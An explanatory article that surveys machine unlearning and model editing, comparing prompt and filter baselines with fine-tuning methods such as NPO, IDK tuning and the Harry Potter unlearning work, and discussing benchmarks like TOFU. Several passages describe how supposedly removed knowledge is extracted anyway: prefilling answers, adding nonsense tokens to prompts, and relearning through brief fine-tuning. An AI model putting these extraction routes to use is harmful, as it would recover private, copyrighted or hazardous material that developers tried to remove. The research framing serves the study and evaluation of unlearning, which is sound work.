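# Fine-tuning and prompting baselines for machine unlearning and model editing

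## What unlearning, model editing and a baseline are

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material, such as one person's records, a copyrighted book or advice on making a pathogen. Model editing, also called knowledge editing, changes how a model answers questions about a particular fact, with the aim of leaving everything else unchanged. Researchers in both fields have built specialized algorithms, but a developer could also try a simpler, much cheaper method, such as telling the model in plain English to avoid the subject or training it briefly on preferred answers. A simple method like this is called a baseline when researchers run it under the same conditions as a new method to find out what the new one adds.

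### How a model holds a fact

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. Once the model has been trained on enough sentences about Kazakhstan, its weights make the name of the country's capital a likely continuation of "The capital of Kazakhstan is".

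That fact is spread across many weights, which also contribute to other things, so nobody can find it in the model and delete it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where an administrator can do both with an entry.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This changes the model's weights, so the effects can reach well beyond those examples. Lizzo and Heck (2026) warn in *Unlearning in LLMs* that fine-tuning may suppress a behavior and damage unrelated abilities. A system prompt is text that the developer places before every user's message. It steers the model's answers without changing the weights, so deleting it restores the model's original behavior.

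### Two standards for unlearning

The strict standard grew out of privacy law, in particular the European right to have personal data erased. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state it formally. Take the full training data *D* and the part to be forgotten, the forget set *F*. What remains is the retain set *R*. Now train a fresh model on *R* alone. Unlearning succeeds if its result is indistinguishable from this retain-only model. Training involves chance, so the definition compares the whole range of models that each procedure might produce:

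Dist( L(Θ′), L(Θ_R) ) ≤ τ

Here Θ′ is the unlearned model, Θ_R is a retain-only model, L is the probability distribution over possible outcomes, and τ is the largest tolerated difference. The distance can measure differences in weights or behavior.

If a deleted fact also appears elsewhere in the retain set, the retain-only model will have learned it, so the unlearned model should retain it too. Unlearning can also require removing abilities. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission. If the model only refuses those particular problems but keeps the general skill it gained from them, it has not unlearned anything in the strict sense.

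Under the looser standard, the model only has to stop producing the knowledge. Bogen and colleagues call this suppression, as opposed to removal, and point out that neither guarantees the other. A model can keep a phone number in its weights and never print it, and a model trained without any copyrighted picture of Spider-Man may still draw something very like him by generalizing from its other training data.

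Researchers disagree about whether some methods count as removal or suppression. Negative preference optimization (NPO), one of the best-known unlearning methods, lowers the probability of forget-set answers relative to the original model. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort methods by intention and count NPO as an attempt at removal. Yoon and colleagues list it under suppression. They reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that guarantee a match with a retain-only model, which NPO generally does not. Their requirement seems more useful for judging results, since an experiment can test for a match but not for an intention. Very few methods meet it, however. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, reviewed three families of methods and found none that produced a model equivalent to a retrained one.

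Retraining a large model to obtain the reference is usually too expensive. Some researchers therefore fine-tune a model on invented facts, then try to remove them. They can cheaply obtain a reference by repeating this small training run on only the data to be retained. But facts added by fine-tuning may be unrealistically easy to remove. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied NPO to models that handle both images and text, and compared real landmarks and faces with fictitious ones added this way. Accuracy on the fictitious ones dropped sharply within the first pass over the data, but accuracy on the real ones fell much more slowly.

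### Editing one fact

In 2022 Kazakhstan changed the name of its capital from Nur-Sultan back to Astana. A model trained on text from the years just before may still answer "Nur-Sultan" when asked for the capital. An edit should make it answer "Astana", and researchers usually check three things. Reliability is whether the edited model gives the new answer to the original question. Generalization is whether it also gives that answer to a rewording, such as "Which city is Kazakhstan's seat of government?" Specificity is whether its answers about related facts stay the same, so that it still names Bishkek as the capital of Kyrgyzstan.

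The specialized approach, locate-then-edit, finds the weights thought to store the fact and computes a targeted change to them. The best-known example is ROME, which *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2024) describes as identifying and manipulating the layers and neurons responsible for factual predictions.

Some papers use editing to unlearn, by overwriting the unwanted answer with another. Yoon and colleagues object that overwriting is a different operation from unlearning. There is no particular reason a model that never saw the forget set would give the replacement answer.

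### The simple alternatives

Six simple methods compete with the specialized ones.

- An instruction in the system prompt tells the model to act as if it knew nothing about a subject.
- A filter inspects each question before it reaches the model, or each answer before it reaches the user. The filter can be another language model, a small trained classifier or a plain search for forbidden names. As the baseline descriptions in *ICCU* (2026) spell out for the input kind, it accepts or refuses each query and leaves the underlying model unmodified.
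- "I don't know" (IDK) fine-tuning trains the model on forget-set questions whose true answers the developer has replaced with statements of ignorance. It also goes by the name rejection tuning, for instance in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026).
- Refusal training fine-tunes the model to decline questions on a topic. The line between this and IDK fine-tuning is blurry, though "I don't know" is a false statement about the model and "I can't help with that" isn't.
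- Constrained fine-tuning trains the model on the desired answer in the ordinary way, but limits how far the weights may move or which layers may change.
- For an edit, the developer can simply put the new fact in the prompt: "Kazakhstan's capital is now called Astana."

Guardrails are prompts and filters placed around an unchanged model. They are easy to try and to reverse, and they can also be used to build more involved methods. *DUET* (2026) uses a model given a careful unlearning instruction as a baseline, and also as the teacher for its own method, which trains a second model to behave like the first without the instruction.

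### What an attacker can reach

Whether a guardrail is a serious alternative depends on what the person seeking the knowledge can do. They may only be able to ask the model questions through a chat website or a paid API. They may have the weights, because the developer published them or someone stole them. Or they may be allowed to fine-tune the model, training it further on examples they choose.

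In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) assume a user with interface access who asks ordinary questions about the forbidden subject and doesn't try to trick the system. They justify this by arguing that most benchmarks evaluate only outputs. They add that unlearning comes too late to protect privacy once a developer has released the original weights, because the old copies still exist. Shankar and colleagues agree that most published evaluations assume query-only access, but think this understates the threat for most real deployments.

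An invented example, with made-up numbers, shows how much the choice matters. A company has trained a model on documents that include one customer's medical file. At first, the model correctly answers 95 of 100 questions about the file. The company tries three remedies, and testers count how many answers they can still extract after each.

| Access | Output filter | IDK fine-tuning | Specialized unlearning |
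|---|---|---|---|
| Questions through an interface | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| Possession of the weights | 95 | 55 | 20 |
| Weights plus fine-tuning on part of the file | 95 | 90 | 85 |

The filter is easily the most effective method against someone who can only use the model through the interface. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the filter. They can also get around much of the IDK fine-tuning by writing the first words of an answer and letting the model continue past the point where "I don't know" would have come. The specialized method works best against this attacker. If the attacker also trains the model on a few pages of the file, the model can produce the rest again whichever method was used, and the methods hardly differ.

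Some companies let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's own servers. The output filter could remain in place there and might well perform best again.

The bottom rows of the table have real counterparts. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) states that input and output guards remain useful in a deployed service but cannot stop someone from retraining the weights. Supposedly removed knowledge can also return after a little further training, which is called relearning. Deeb and Roger (2024) measured this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts that could not be guessed from the fine-tuning data. For knowledge from the original training, this recovered 88% of the accuracy the models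 had before unlearning. So the fact that a specialized method changes the weights does not show that it removes the knowledge.

### Four tests of a fair comparison

Even with the access settled, a comparison can still favor one side. Four conditions catch most of the ways this happens.

A method and the baseline it is compared with should get equal tuning effort. Every training method has settings, most importantly the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Chew and colleagues compared two unlearning methods, KL minimization and RMU (which scrambles a model's internal activations on the targeted material), on the same model, using the same learning rate for both. RMU did clearly better at a rate of 0.00001, where KL minimization seemed to do nothing, but KL minimization did much better at 0.00005. Five of the eight earlier benchmarks they reviewed had used one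 configuration for all methods.

Gradient difference, an old and simple method, raises the model's error on the forget set while training normally on the retain set. When each of nine methods was tuned separately, gradient difference ranked first on one model and second on the other. IDK fine-tuning ranked second and third, respectively, and NPO ranked last on both.

Another way to make comparisons fairer is to give every method the same tuning budget. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) gave each method 27 tuning trials in *OpenUnlearning*, but found that the rule for picking the best trial can still change the ranking. Prompts need tuning as well. Thaker and colleagues arrived at theirs by trial and error, then used the same generic wording for every model, which probably understates how well prompting can work.

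Giving every method the same data is harder, because methods need different kinds of data. A name filter needs a list of names, and IDK fine-tuning needs questions. *Decouple to Forget* (2026) notes that some unlearning methods use only the forget set, while others also use a retain set or a reference model. A baseline should at least get any data that the new method had and the baseline could have used. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), for example, gave every baseline that trains on harmful material the same 40,000 examples and the same data for preserving other abilities.

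The methods should also do equal damage to other abilities. Any method can erase a fact by wrecking the model, so a forgetting score means little until one knows its price. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, found a neat way to equalize the price. They blend the weights from before and after unlearning,

(1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after,

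and choose the largest α that still preserves a set share of the original performance on retained material. Only then do they compare forgetting. Their yardstick is extraction strength, which is high when a model needs only a short piece of a memorized answer to complete the rest.

In one of their experiments, with a tenth of the training data to forget, gradient difference and NPO both ended at 0.777 on retained material. The score on the forget set fell from 0.831 to 0.098 with gradient difference and to 0.370 with NPO. However, the two methods nearly tied on paraphrased questions, and NPO was well ahead on the original wording when there was only a twentieth of the data to forget. Blending also can't be used with a filter, which has no changed weights to blend. The nearest equivalent is to count the harmless questions the filter blocks.

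Finally, the metric should not favor one side by construction. Many benchmarks count a model as having forgotten when it fails to give the right answer. Yoon and colleagues point out that this rewards any method designed only to block answers. Refusing every question can push the score to zero, while a model trained only on the retained data would score somewhat above zero because some of its guesses would be partly right.

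For this reason, IDK fine-tuning's strong result in Chew and colleagues' ranking deserves some suspicion. On one of their models, it cut accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about images of the forgotten subjects from 51.6% to 6.1%, but accuracy on classification questions about such images fell only from 74.9% to 60.8%. The model evidently retained much of the knowledge, and whether it showed that knowledge depended on the question format.

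Tests can also be biased against filters. The score called forget quality is based on whether a model's answer probabilities match those of a retain-only model. A filter fails such a test almost automatically, as Thaker and colleagues concede about their own filter. They reply that a user at an interface never has the retain-only model to compare against. That is a fair reply if the goal is to keep users from seeing the material, but it is irrelevant if the law demands removal.

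Some metrics are also more accurate than others. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models that had seen a set of facts and 30 that had not, then measured how often each metric scored a model from the first group above one from the second. The rate was 79% for a common measure of word overlap with the correct answer and 92% for extraction strength, compared with 50% for chance.

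## Forgetting Harry Potter with a two-sentence instruction

In October 2023, two Microsoft researchers published *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), an attempt to make a language model forget the Harry Potter novels. They used Llama-2-7B, a chat model with seven billion weights that Meta had released for anyone to download. Meta had used over 184,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to train it, so retraining it without the books was impractical. Their fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour. Within months, other researchers were testing how much of the effect they could get by just telling the model to act as if it didn't know the books.

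### How the fine-tuning works

Eldan and Russinovich found that the obvious approach, training the model to lower the probability of each next word in the books, worked poorly. Most words in a novel have nothing to do with its plot. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", penalizing the last word mostly damages the model's ability to complete "my name is". And if the model assigns very high probability to Ron and Hermione as Harry's best friends, lowering the probability of "Ron" just makes "Hermione" the most likely word.

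They instead trained the model towards a harmless alternative. For every token in the books, they wanted the prediction a model would make if it had never been trained on the books. They called this the generic prediction and estimated it in two ways.

The first way uses a copy of the model that knows the books even better. They trained this "reinforced" model further on the novels and on synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them, about 3.1 million tokens in all. It completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing else in the prompt points to Harry Potter. A token that scores higher in the reinforced model than in the original probably owes something to the books, so the formula pushes it down:

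v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Each v lists a model's scores for all possible next tokens. ReLU keeps positive differences and turns negative ones into zero, so the formula penalizes only tokens that score higher in the reinforced model than in the original. α scales the penalty, and Eldan and Russinovich set it to 5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Ron" scores 10 in the original model and 11 in the reinforced one, while "a" scores 7 in both. "Ron" drops to 10 − 5 × 1 = 5 and "a" stays at 7, so "a" becomes the new target.

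The formula fails when the original model already gives "Ron" such a high score that more training barely changes it. It also backfires if training raises the score of "Hermione" and lowers that of "Ron", because the formula then penalizes only "Hermione".

The second way uses a dictionary of about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books, each with a neutral substitute. GPT-4 compiled it from passages of the books, replacing Hogwarts with "Mystic Academy", Quidditch with "Skyball" and Ron with "Tom". Eldan and Russinovich put the substitutes into the text and recorded what the original model predicted next. The model is likely to continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic", but if an ordinary name replaces "Harry Potter", it is likely to predict something like "art".

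To combine the two, they used the scores from the altered text as v_baseline in the formula and took the highest-scoring token as the target. They then fine-tuned the original model for roughly 150 steps to predict these targets from the *unaltered* text. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) describes this as a teacher and a student, with the student trained to make the same predictions from the real names as the teacher makes from the disguised ones.

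The substitutions could also cause inconsistencies, such as a character called Harry introducing himself as Jon. To limit these, Eldan and Russinovich trained only on the first appearance of each dictionary term in a passage.

They tested the resulting model on 300 prompts, mostly unfinished sentences about the wizarding world. GPT-4 graded the completions for "familiarity". It gave a name or detail unique to the books five times as much credit as general wizardry that the prompt hadn't hinted at, and gave no credit for lucky guesses. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.040 after 20 steps of fine-tuning and to 0.007 after 120. The model lost between 0.6 and 2.6 percentage points on seven general benchmarks. Using the dictionary alone could match the familiarity score, but it lowered the benchmark scores more. Using the reinforced model alone had no effect on prompts as basic as "Harry Potter's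 best friends are".

Eldan and Russinovich acknowledged that the model still listed Hogwarts when asked for fictional schools. They judged GPT-4 too inaccurate a grader to rely on for the final model, so they also inspected the completions by hand. They suspected that the method benefited from the books' many distinctive names and might do worse on non-fiction. They released the model and invited others to look for any knowledge of the books that remained.

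### The instruction as a baseline

They did not compare their method with a prompt, as was normal at the time. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, listed 17 earlier papers and found a prompting baseline in only one, *In-Context Unlearning* (2023). That method puts labeled examples in the prompt and flips the label of the one to be forgotten, so it suits classification tasks better than novels.

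Thaker and colleagues used a much simpler method, adding an instruction before each of the 300 Harry Potter prompts. They told the model that it was supposed to unlearn the series and should answer "as if you never knew about it". They also told it, "Don't tell anyone that you unlearned anything." They tested five models using the same familiarity score, expressed on a scale from 0 to 5.

The instruction was clearly less effective than fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B, the only model on which the two can be compared. It cut the score by about half, whereas twenty steps of fine-tuning had cut it by 86%. In one failure, the model was asked for the potion that lets the drinker take on another person's appearance. It said it had never heard of it, paused "dramatically" and answered "Polyjuice Potion!"

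The instruction worked better on larger models. Llama-2-13B with the prompt scored lower than the 7B model after 20 steps of fine-tuning, and GPT-4 with the prompt beat every Llama model, including the fully fine-tuned one. But these comparisons change both the model and the method. A fair test would need a fine-tuned 13B model, which Thaker and colleagues didn't have, and they acknowledge that the results are not directly comparable. The abstract of the workshop version, *I'm not familiar with the name Harry Potter*, nevertheless describes prompting as "comparable" to fine-tuning, which is true for Harry Potter only when the prompted model is larger than the fine-tuned one.

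GPT-4's low score also often came from refusals, such as a reply that it had no information about the Hogwarts headmaster. A model not trained on the books would probably have just continued the story.

The instruction also did more damage to some unrelated abilities. These are Llama-2-7B's accuracies on the four general benchmarks that Thaker and colleagues ran:

| Benchmark | Original | With the instruction | 120 steps of fine-tuning |
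|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-easy | 0.744 | 0.639 | 0.724 |
| ARC-challenge | 0.440 | 0.455 | 0.414 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.189 | 0.557 |

Results on the first three, which are science questions, are mixed. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible of four endings to a short description, so the score of 0.189 is worse than the 0.25 expected from random guessing. The instruction probably interfered with how the model handled the test format, rather than destroying its common sense. Thaker and colleagues likewise took the drop as a sign that these models are very sensitive to how a question is asked. A developer might avoid most of the damage by adding the instruction only to questions about Harry Potter, but that requires a filter to recognize them.

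### What was left in the fine-tuned model

Lynch and colleagues ran their own prompt baseline on Llama-2-7B, with two wordings. One told the model that it knew nothing about Harry Potter and should answer incorrectly. The other was a plea, which said that any display of knowledge would make the user extremely sad because the user was hiding it from copyright lawyers. Both lowered familiarity, but not to the level of Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuned model. Two teams, using three wordings in total, therefore found that fine-tuning lowered familiarity more than prompting did on this model.

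The familiarity score is less convincing. Lynch and colleagues confirmed that the fine-tuned model scored 77% lower than the original on familiarity with the books, but they suspected that the measure suited the method unusually well. A completion scores high if it contains Harry Potter terms, and the fine-tuning had taught the model to avoid those terms.

They therefore had GPT-4 write 1,239 trivia questions. When the model only had to choose between two answers, most of the gap between the fine-tuned model and the original disappeared. On short-answer questions, the fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the right answer from a model's internal activations. On easy questions, the probes did as well with the fine-tuned model as with the original. They compared the prompt with fine-tuning only on familiarity,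 so fine-tuning's lead over the prompt might also have shrunk on the trivia questions.

The fine-tuning also damaged knowledge of related subjects that the general benchmarks didn't cover. Familiarity dropped in four of five such subjects, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films.

Ordinary questions could also reveal some knowledge of the books. In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) downloaded the released model and asked it ten questions. Two answers named Harry Potter. One of them correctly explained what a muggle is, but credited the series to Terry Pratchett. Shostack also asked GPT-4 to act like a model trained to forget Harry Potter. It mentioned the series in its first reply, but not after Shostack made the instruction stricter. The experiment is tiny, but it shows that extracting the knowledge took no special skill.

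Further training recovered much more. Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, and its familiarity came close to that of the original Llama-2. This test somewhat overstated the recovery, since those books directly answer some of the test questions. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test. They trained their own copy of Llama-2-7B on Harry Potter material, then used Eldan and Russinovich's method to make the model forget it. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model now answered "Emily". They then trained it on excerpts without any sentences containing "Hermione" or "Granger", and it answered "Hermione Granger" again. This kind of recovery worked more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but became harder the longer the unlearning had gone on.

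### Can a prompt count as unlearning?

The case against prompts is that they leave the weights unchanged, so the knowledge is still there. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, argue that methods working on the input may not produce "genuinely unlearned models" and may forget less than methods that change the weights. They compare input-based methods to defenses in image recognition that looked secure only because the usual attacks worked poorly against them, and that better attacks broke.

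Thaker and colleagues reply that outputs are what matter for someone who can only use an interface, because that person sees nothing else. They add that nobody had shown that fine-tuning removes the knowledge either.

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) examined both kinds of method in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, which makes the paper a good test of the case against prompts. They count a text as memorized if a prompt shorter than the text can make the model produce it exactly. First they instructed Llama-2-7B not to give famous quotes. The model refused to give one, but it produced the quote when they added a few nonsense tokens to the request. The number of tokens needed was nearly the same with and without the instruction, so the critics are right that a prompt leaves the knowledge in place.

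But Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested Eldan and Russinovich's model. They elicited 57% of the Harry Potter answers from the original model and 50% from the fine-tuned one, using prompts designed to force an answer without giving it away. Anyone who rejects the prompt because the model still has the knowledge should therefore reject this fine-tuning too, which strongly supports Thaker and colleagues' second reply.

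Fine-tuning is still harder to undo than a prompt. Anyone who holds the weights can simply delete the prompt, but undoing the fine-tuning requires finding tokens that bring back the forgotten material or training the model again. For Llama-2, this difference didn't matter in practice, because anyone could still download the original model from Meta.

The first reply is sound, but it shows only that a prompt belongs in the comparison. On Llama-2-7B, the prompt lost on outputs, the measure proposed in that reply. Thaker and colleagues also didn't test attempts to get around the instruction, and they concede that prompts may be more vulnerable to them. A prompt that works on one subject may not work on another; for example, a similar instruction had no effect on a model's answers about fictional authors.

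Prompting has one advantage that the familiarity score does not measure. Thaker and colleagues found that prompted models more often declined to answer, which is less likely to mislead people than an invented answer. When asked who Harry Potter is, the fine-tuned model replied that he is a British actor, writer and director. Liu and colleagues object that invented answers like this blur the line between a legitimate answer and a hallucination.

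Later authors have disagreed about what counts as unlearning. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) includes prompts and other guardrails as a form of unlearning that takes few resources but may be open to attack. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Bogen and colleagues class system prompts, filters and most fine-tuning methods as suppression, and argue that none of these has much to do with unlearning. On their account, the prompt and the fine-tuning would probably both fail to satisfy a law that required a company to remove the books from its training data, but either might satisfy a law that covered only what users see.

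These experiments used models that are now several generations old, and the prompt's results improved with each larger model that Thaker and colleagues tried. Even with these older models, they thought a company that receives a deletion request could add an instruction the same day, then fine-tune the model on its prompted answers for a more lasting change.

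## Training a model to say "I don't know" about fictional authors

Nobody has a copy of Llama-2 trained without Harry Potter, so the experiments on the novels couldn't show whether any method matched a retain-only model. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by inventing the material to forget, so that training a retain-only model took little compute. They used GPT-4 to make up 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned language models on all 4,000 pairs. Then they tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data).

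IDK fine-tuning, a simple baseline, was one of the four methods originally tested on this benchmark. In later comparisons it has ranked anywhere from last to slightly ahead of NPO, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers chose to measure.

### How TOFU scores forgetting

The fictional authors had to be new to the model and varied. GPT-4 first produced writers born mostly in the 1970s, whose book titles often contained "echoes" and "whispers". Maini and colleagues therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs in advance, and took title words from real books.

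After fine-tuning on the fictional authors, Llama-2-7B scored 0.985 on ROUGE, which here measures how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduces in order. Before fine-tuning it scored 0.364, probably because right and wrong answers both repeat much of the question. A refusal repeats almost none of it, so it scores lower, which counts as better unlearning.

TOFU's main test of forgetting looks at probabilities instead of at what the model writes. Each question comes with a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers in similar wording. For example, one question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers is romance. The truth ratio is

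R = (average probability of the wrong answers) / (probability of the paraphrased correct answer)

The probability of each answer is first adjusted for length by raising it to the power 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of tokens in the answer. The paraphrase is used because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence the model trained on.

As an invented example, suppose a model trained on all the authors gives the correct answer, historical fiction, 0.60 and the wrong answers 0.15 on average. Its truth ratio is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. A retain-only model was not trained on the correct answer, so it might give that answer 0.25 and the wrong ones 0.24 on average, for a ratio of 0.96.

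To get from single questions to a verdict, Maini and colleagues compute the ratio for every forget-set question, in both the unlearned model and the retain-only model. They then apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap *D* between the two cumulative distributions. If 40% of one model's ratios lie below 0.5, but only 25% of the other's do, and the gap is no wider anywhere else, then *D* is 0.15. With *N* questions for each model, their formula for the p-value simplifies to

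p = 2 exp(−N D²)

They call this p-value forget quality. A low value means the test easily distinguishes the two models. Researchers usually count anything above 0.05 as a pass.

Forget quality is a p-value, so it depends heavily on the size of the forget set. A gap of 0.15 gives a p-value of about 0.8 on the 1% set (40 questions), 0.02 on the 5% set (200 questions) and 0.0002 on the 10% set (400 questions). So a pass on the smallest set is weak evidence of a match, and a forget quality of 0.6 there doesn't show more forgetting than 0.2 on a larger set.

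The other score, model utility, combines nine measurements: probability, ROUGE and truth ratio, each computed on the retained authors, real authors and general facts about the world. Maini and colleagues use the harmonic mean so that one very bad result lowers the score sharply. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.31.

### What each method trains the model to do

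The methods differ mainly in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. In the table, *p* is the probability of an answer to a forget-set question, and *r* is that probability divided by its value before unlearning. "True" is the answer to be forgotten, and "IDK" is a statement of ignorance. The setting β controls how soon the pressure on an answer eases.

| Method | Loss on the forget set | Typical answer afterwards |
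|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | log p(true) | Repeated words or gibberish |
| IDK fine-tuning | −log p(IDK) | A statement of ignorance |
| NPO | (2/β) log(1 + r(true)^β) | A wrong answer, often a garbled one |
| DPO with IDK | (2/β) log(1 + (r(true) / r(IDK))^β) | A statement of ignorance, sometimes garbled |
| AltPO | (2/β) log(1 + (r(true) / r(alternative))^β) | A plausible false answer |

All of these except plain gradient ascent usually include a second term for ordinary training on the retain set. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with this term added.

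Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train chatbots on pairs of answers, raising the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. For unlearning, "I don't know" is the preferred answer and the true answer is rejected. Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses only the rejected answer. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) introduces AltPO, which replaces "I don't know" with plausible false answers. The model itself writes several for each question, and training on all of them is meant to keep it from settling on one.

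Maini and colleagues call their IDK method "preference optimization", but it is plain fine-tuning on 100 variants of "I don't know", together with retained questions. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO) itself and found it unstable.

Gradient ascent collapses because its loss, the logarithm of the true answer's probability, falls towards minus infinity as that probability approaches zero, so training can always reduce it further. Even after the model can no longer give the answer, the updates stay about as strong as before and damage everything else that depends on the same weights. One model trained with a close relative of gradient ascent answered a question about an author's future plans with a phrase ending in "running running running".

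Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, designed NPO to fix this. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by a weight:

W = 2 r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start *r* is 1, so W is also 1 and the two methods do the same thing. If β is 0.1 and each token in a 20-token answer has become a third as likely, r^β is (3^−20)^0.1, or 1/9, and W is 0.2. NPO then gives that answer a fifth of its original weight, so the update depends more on answers the model is still likely to give.

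Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in a simple logistic-regression model, the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. NPO's drift is therefore much slower, though still unbounded. But the gradient analysis in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that NPO also removes the targeted data less strongly than gradient ascent does.

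IDK fine-tuning can't diverge this way, because the probability of "I don't know" can't rise above 1. But its loss doesn't specifically target the true answer, which becomes less likely only because "I don't know" takes up more of the probability. The wrong answers become less likely for the same reason. If both fall tenfold in the Carmen Montenegro example, the correct answer drops to 0.06, the wrong ones drop to 0.015, and the truth ratio is still 0.25.

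### Results in the first two papers

None of the four methods did well in Maini and colleagues' own tests, which covered Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. On the 1% forget set, no method reached a forget quality of 0.05 on either model, and doubling the training time on Phi-1.5 didn't help. On the larger sets, some models did reach a high forget quality, but only after losing so much utility that they were useless. During IDK fine-tuning, utility fell sharply while forget quality rose, and then both partly reversed. IDK fine-tuning wasn't clearly better or worse than the gradient methods.

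Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the chat version of Llama-2-7B, adding DPO and NPO and averaging over five runs. Some of the older methods now passed on the 1% set, but only versions of NPO passed on the 5% set. On the 10% set, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed while keeping most of the model's utility. IDK fine-tuning and DPO failed on both larger sets, and they also made the models claim ignorance of commonsense facts, which should have been unaffected.

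NPO's lead in that paper is large, but the comparison wasn't perfectly fair. All the methods used the learning rate that Maini and colleagues had chosen for the older baselines, rather than a rate tuned for each method. In later experiments on forgetting half or more of the fictional authors, Zhang and colleagues also tuned the weight of the retain term for NPO.

Mekala and colleagues later got a much better result from DPO with "I don't know". Averaged over three runs on Llama-2, its forget quality was 0.37 on the 10% set, 0.18 on the 5% set and 0.60 on the 1% set, so it passed all three. Differences in tuning most likely explain why the same basic method failed in one paper and passed in the other.

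### Does forget quality penalize a refusal?

A retain-only model usually guesses when asked about an author absent from its training data, so one might expect a model that answers "I don't know" to fail this test automatically.

As Mekala and colleagues point out, forget quality measures only the probabilities a model assigns to sentences fixed in advance, not what the model writes. A model can therefore answer every question with "I don't know" and still pass, provided that it ranks the true answer no higher above the false ones than a model trained only on the retain set would. Their DPO results show that this happens in practice. When plain IDK fine-tuning fails the test, the likely reason is that the model still assigns the true answer too high a probability relative to the false ones, which is a fair reason to mark it down.

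The larger problem is that forget quality is too lenient. Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing random words can pass, because it gives true and false answers similarly tiny probabilities. Utility scores reveal some of these models, but they don't cover questions about the forgotten authors. Mekala and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o mini whether each answer about a forgotten author was sensible and consistent with the question. On the 10% set, NPO had a forget quality of 0.68 and a model utility slightly above the retain-only model's, yet GPT-4o mini accepted only 20% of its answers. The figure was 65% for DPO with "I don't know" and 86% for AltPO.

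By that measure, a refusal is much better than what NPO produces. But Mekala and colleagues also proposed a second test, which probably does penalize refusals by construction. It scores each answer with a gibberish classifier, then checks whether the scores have the same distribution as a retain-only model's. On the 1% set, the DPO model failed this test with a p-value of 0.0000066, even though GPT-4o mini accepted all its answers. The classifier most likely detected the difference in style between stock phrases and fluent guesses.

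That difference counts against refusals if the aim is to hide that anyone asked for a deletion. If a model guesses about most strangers but declines to discuss one person, the refusal is evidence of a request. For most other purposes, I-don't-know answers seem preferable. AltPO comes closest to the retain-only standard by training the model to make things up, and a real person who had asked a company to delete their data might well object if the model invented a birthplace and a career for them.

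### IDK fine-tuning with separate tuning

Dorna and colleagues ran the fairest of these comparisons, since they tuned each method separately. They used Llama-3.2-1B, a newer but smaller model, and asked paraphrased questions instead of the ones in the training data. Their forgetting score combines four metrics, including extraction strength and the truth ratio, which they redefined so that a higher value means more remaining knowledge. Their privacy score measures how closely a model resembles a retain-only model under attacks designed to identify which texts were in the training data.

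The table gives their results for the methods described above, plus RMU and SimNPO, which performed best. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model. Higher scores are better throughout, and the last two columns are harmonic means.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
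| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IDK fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
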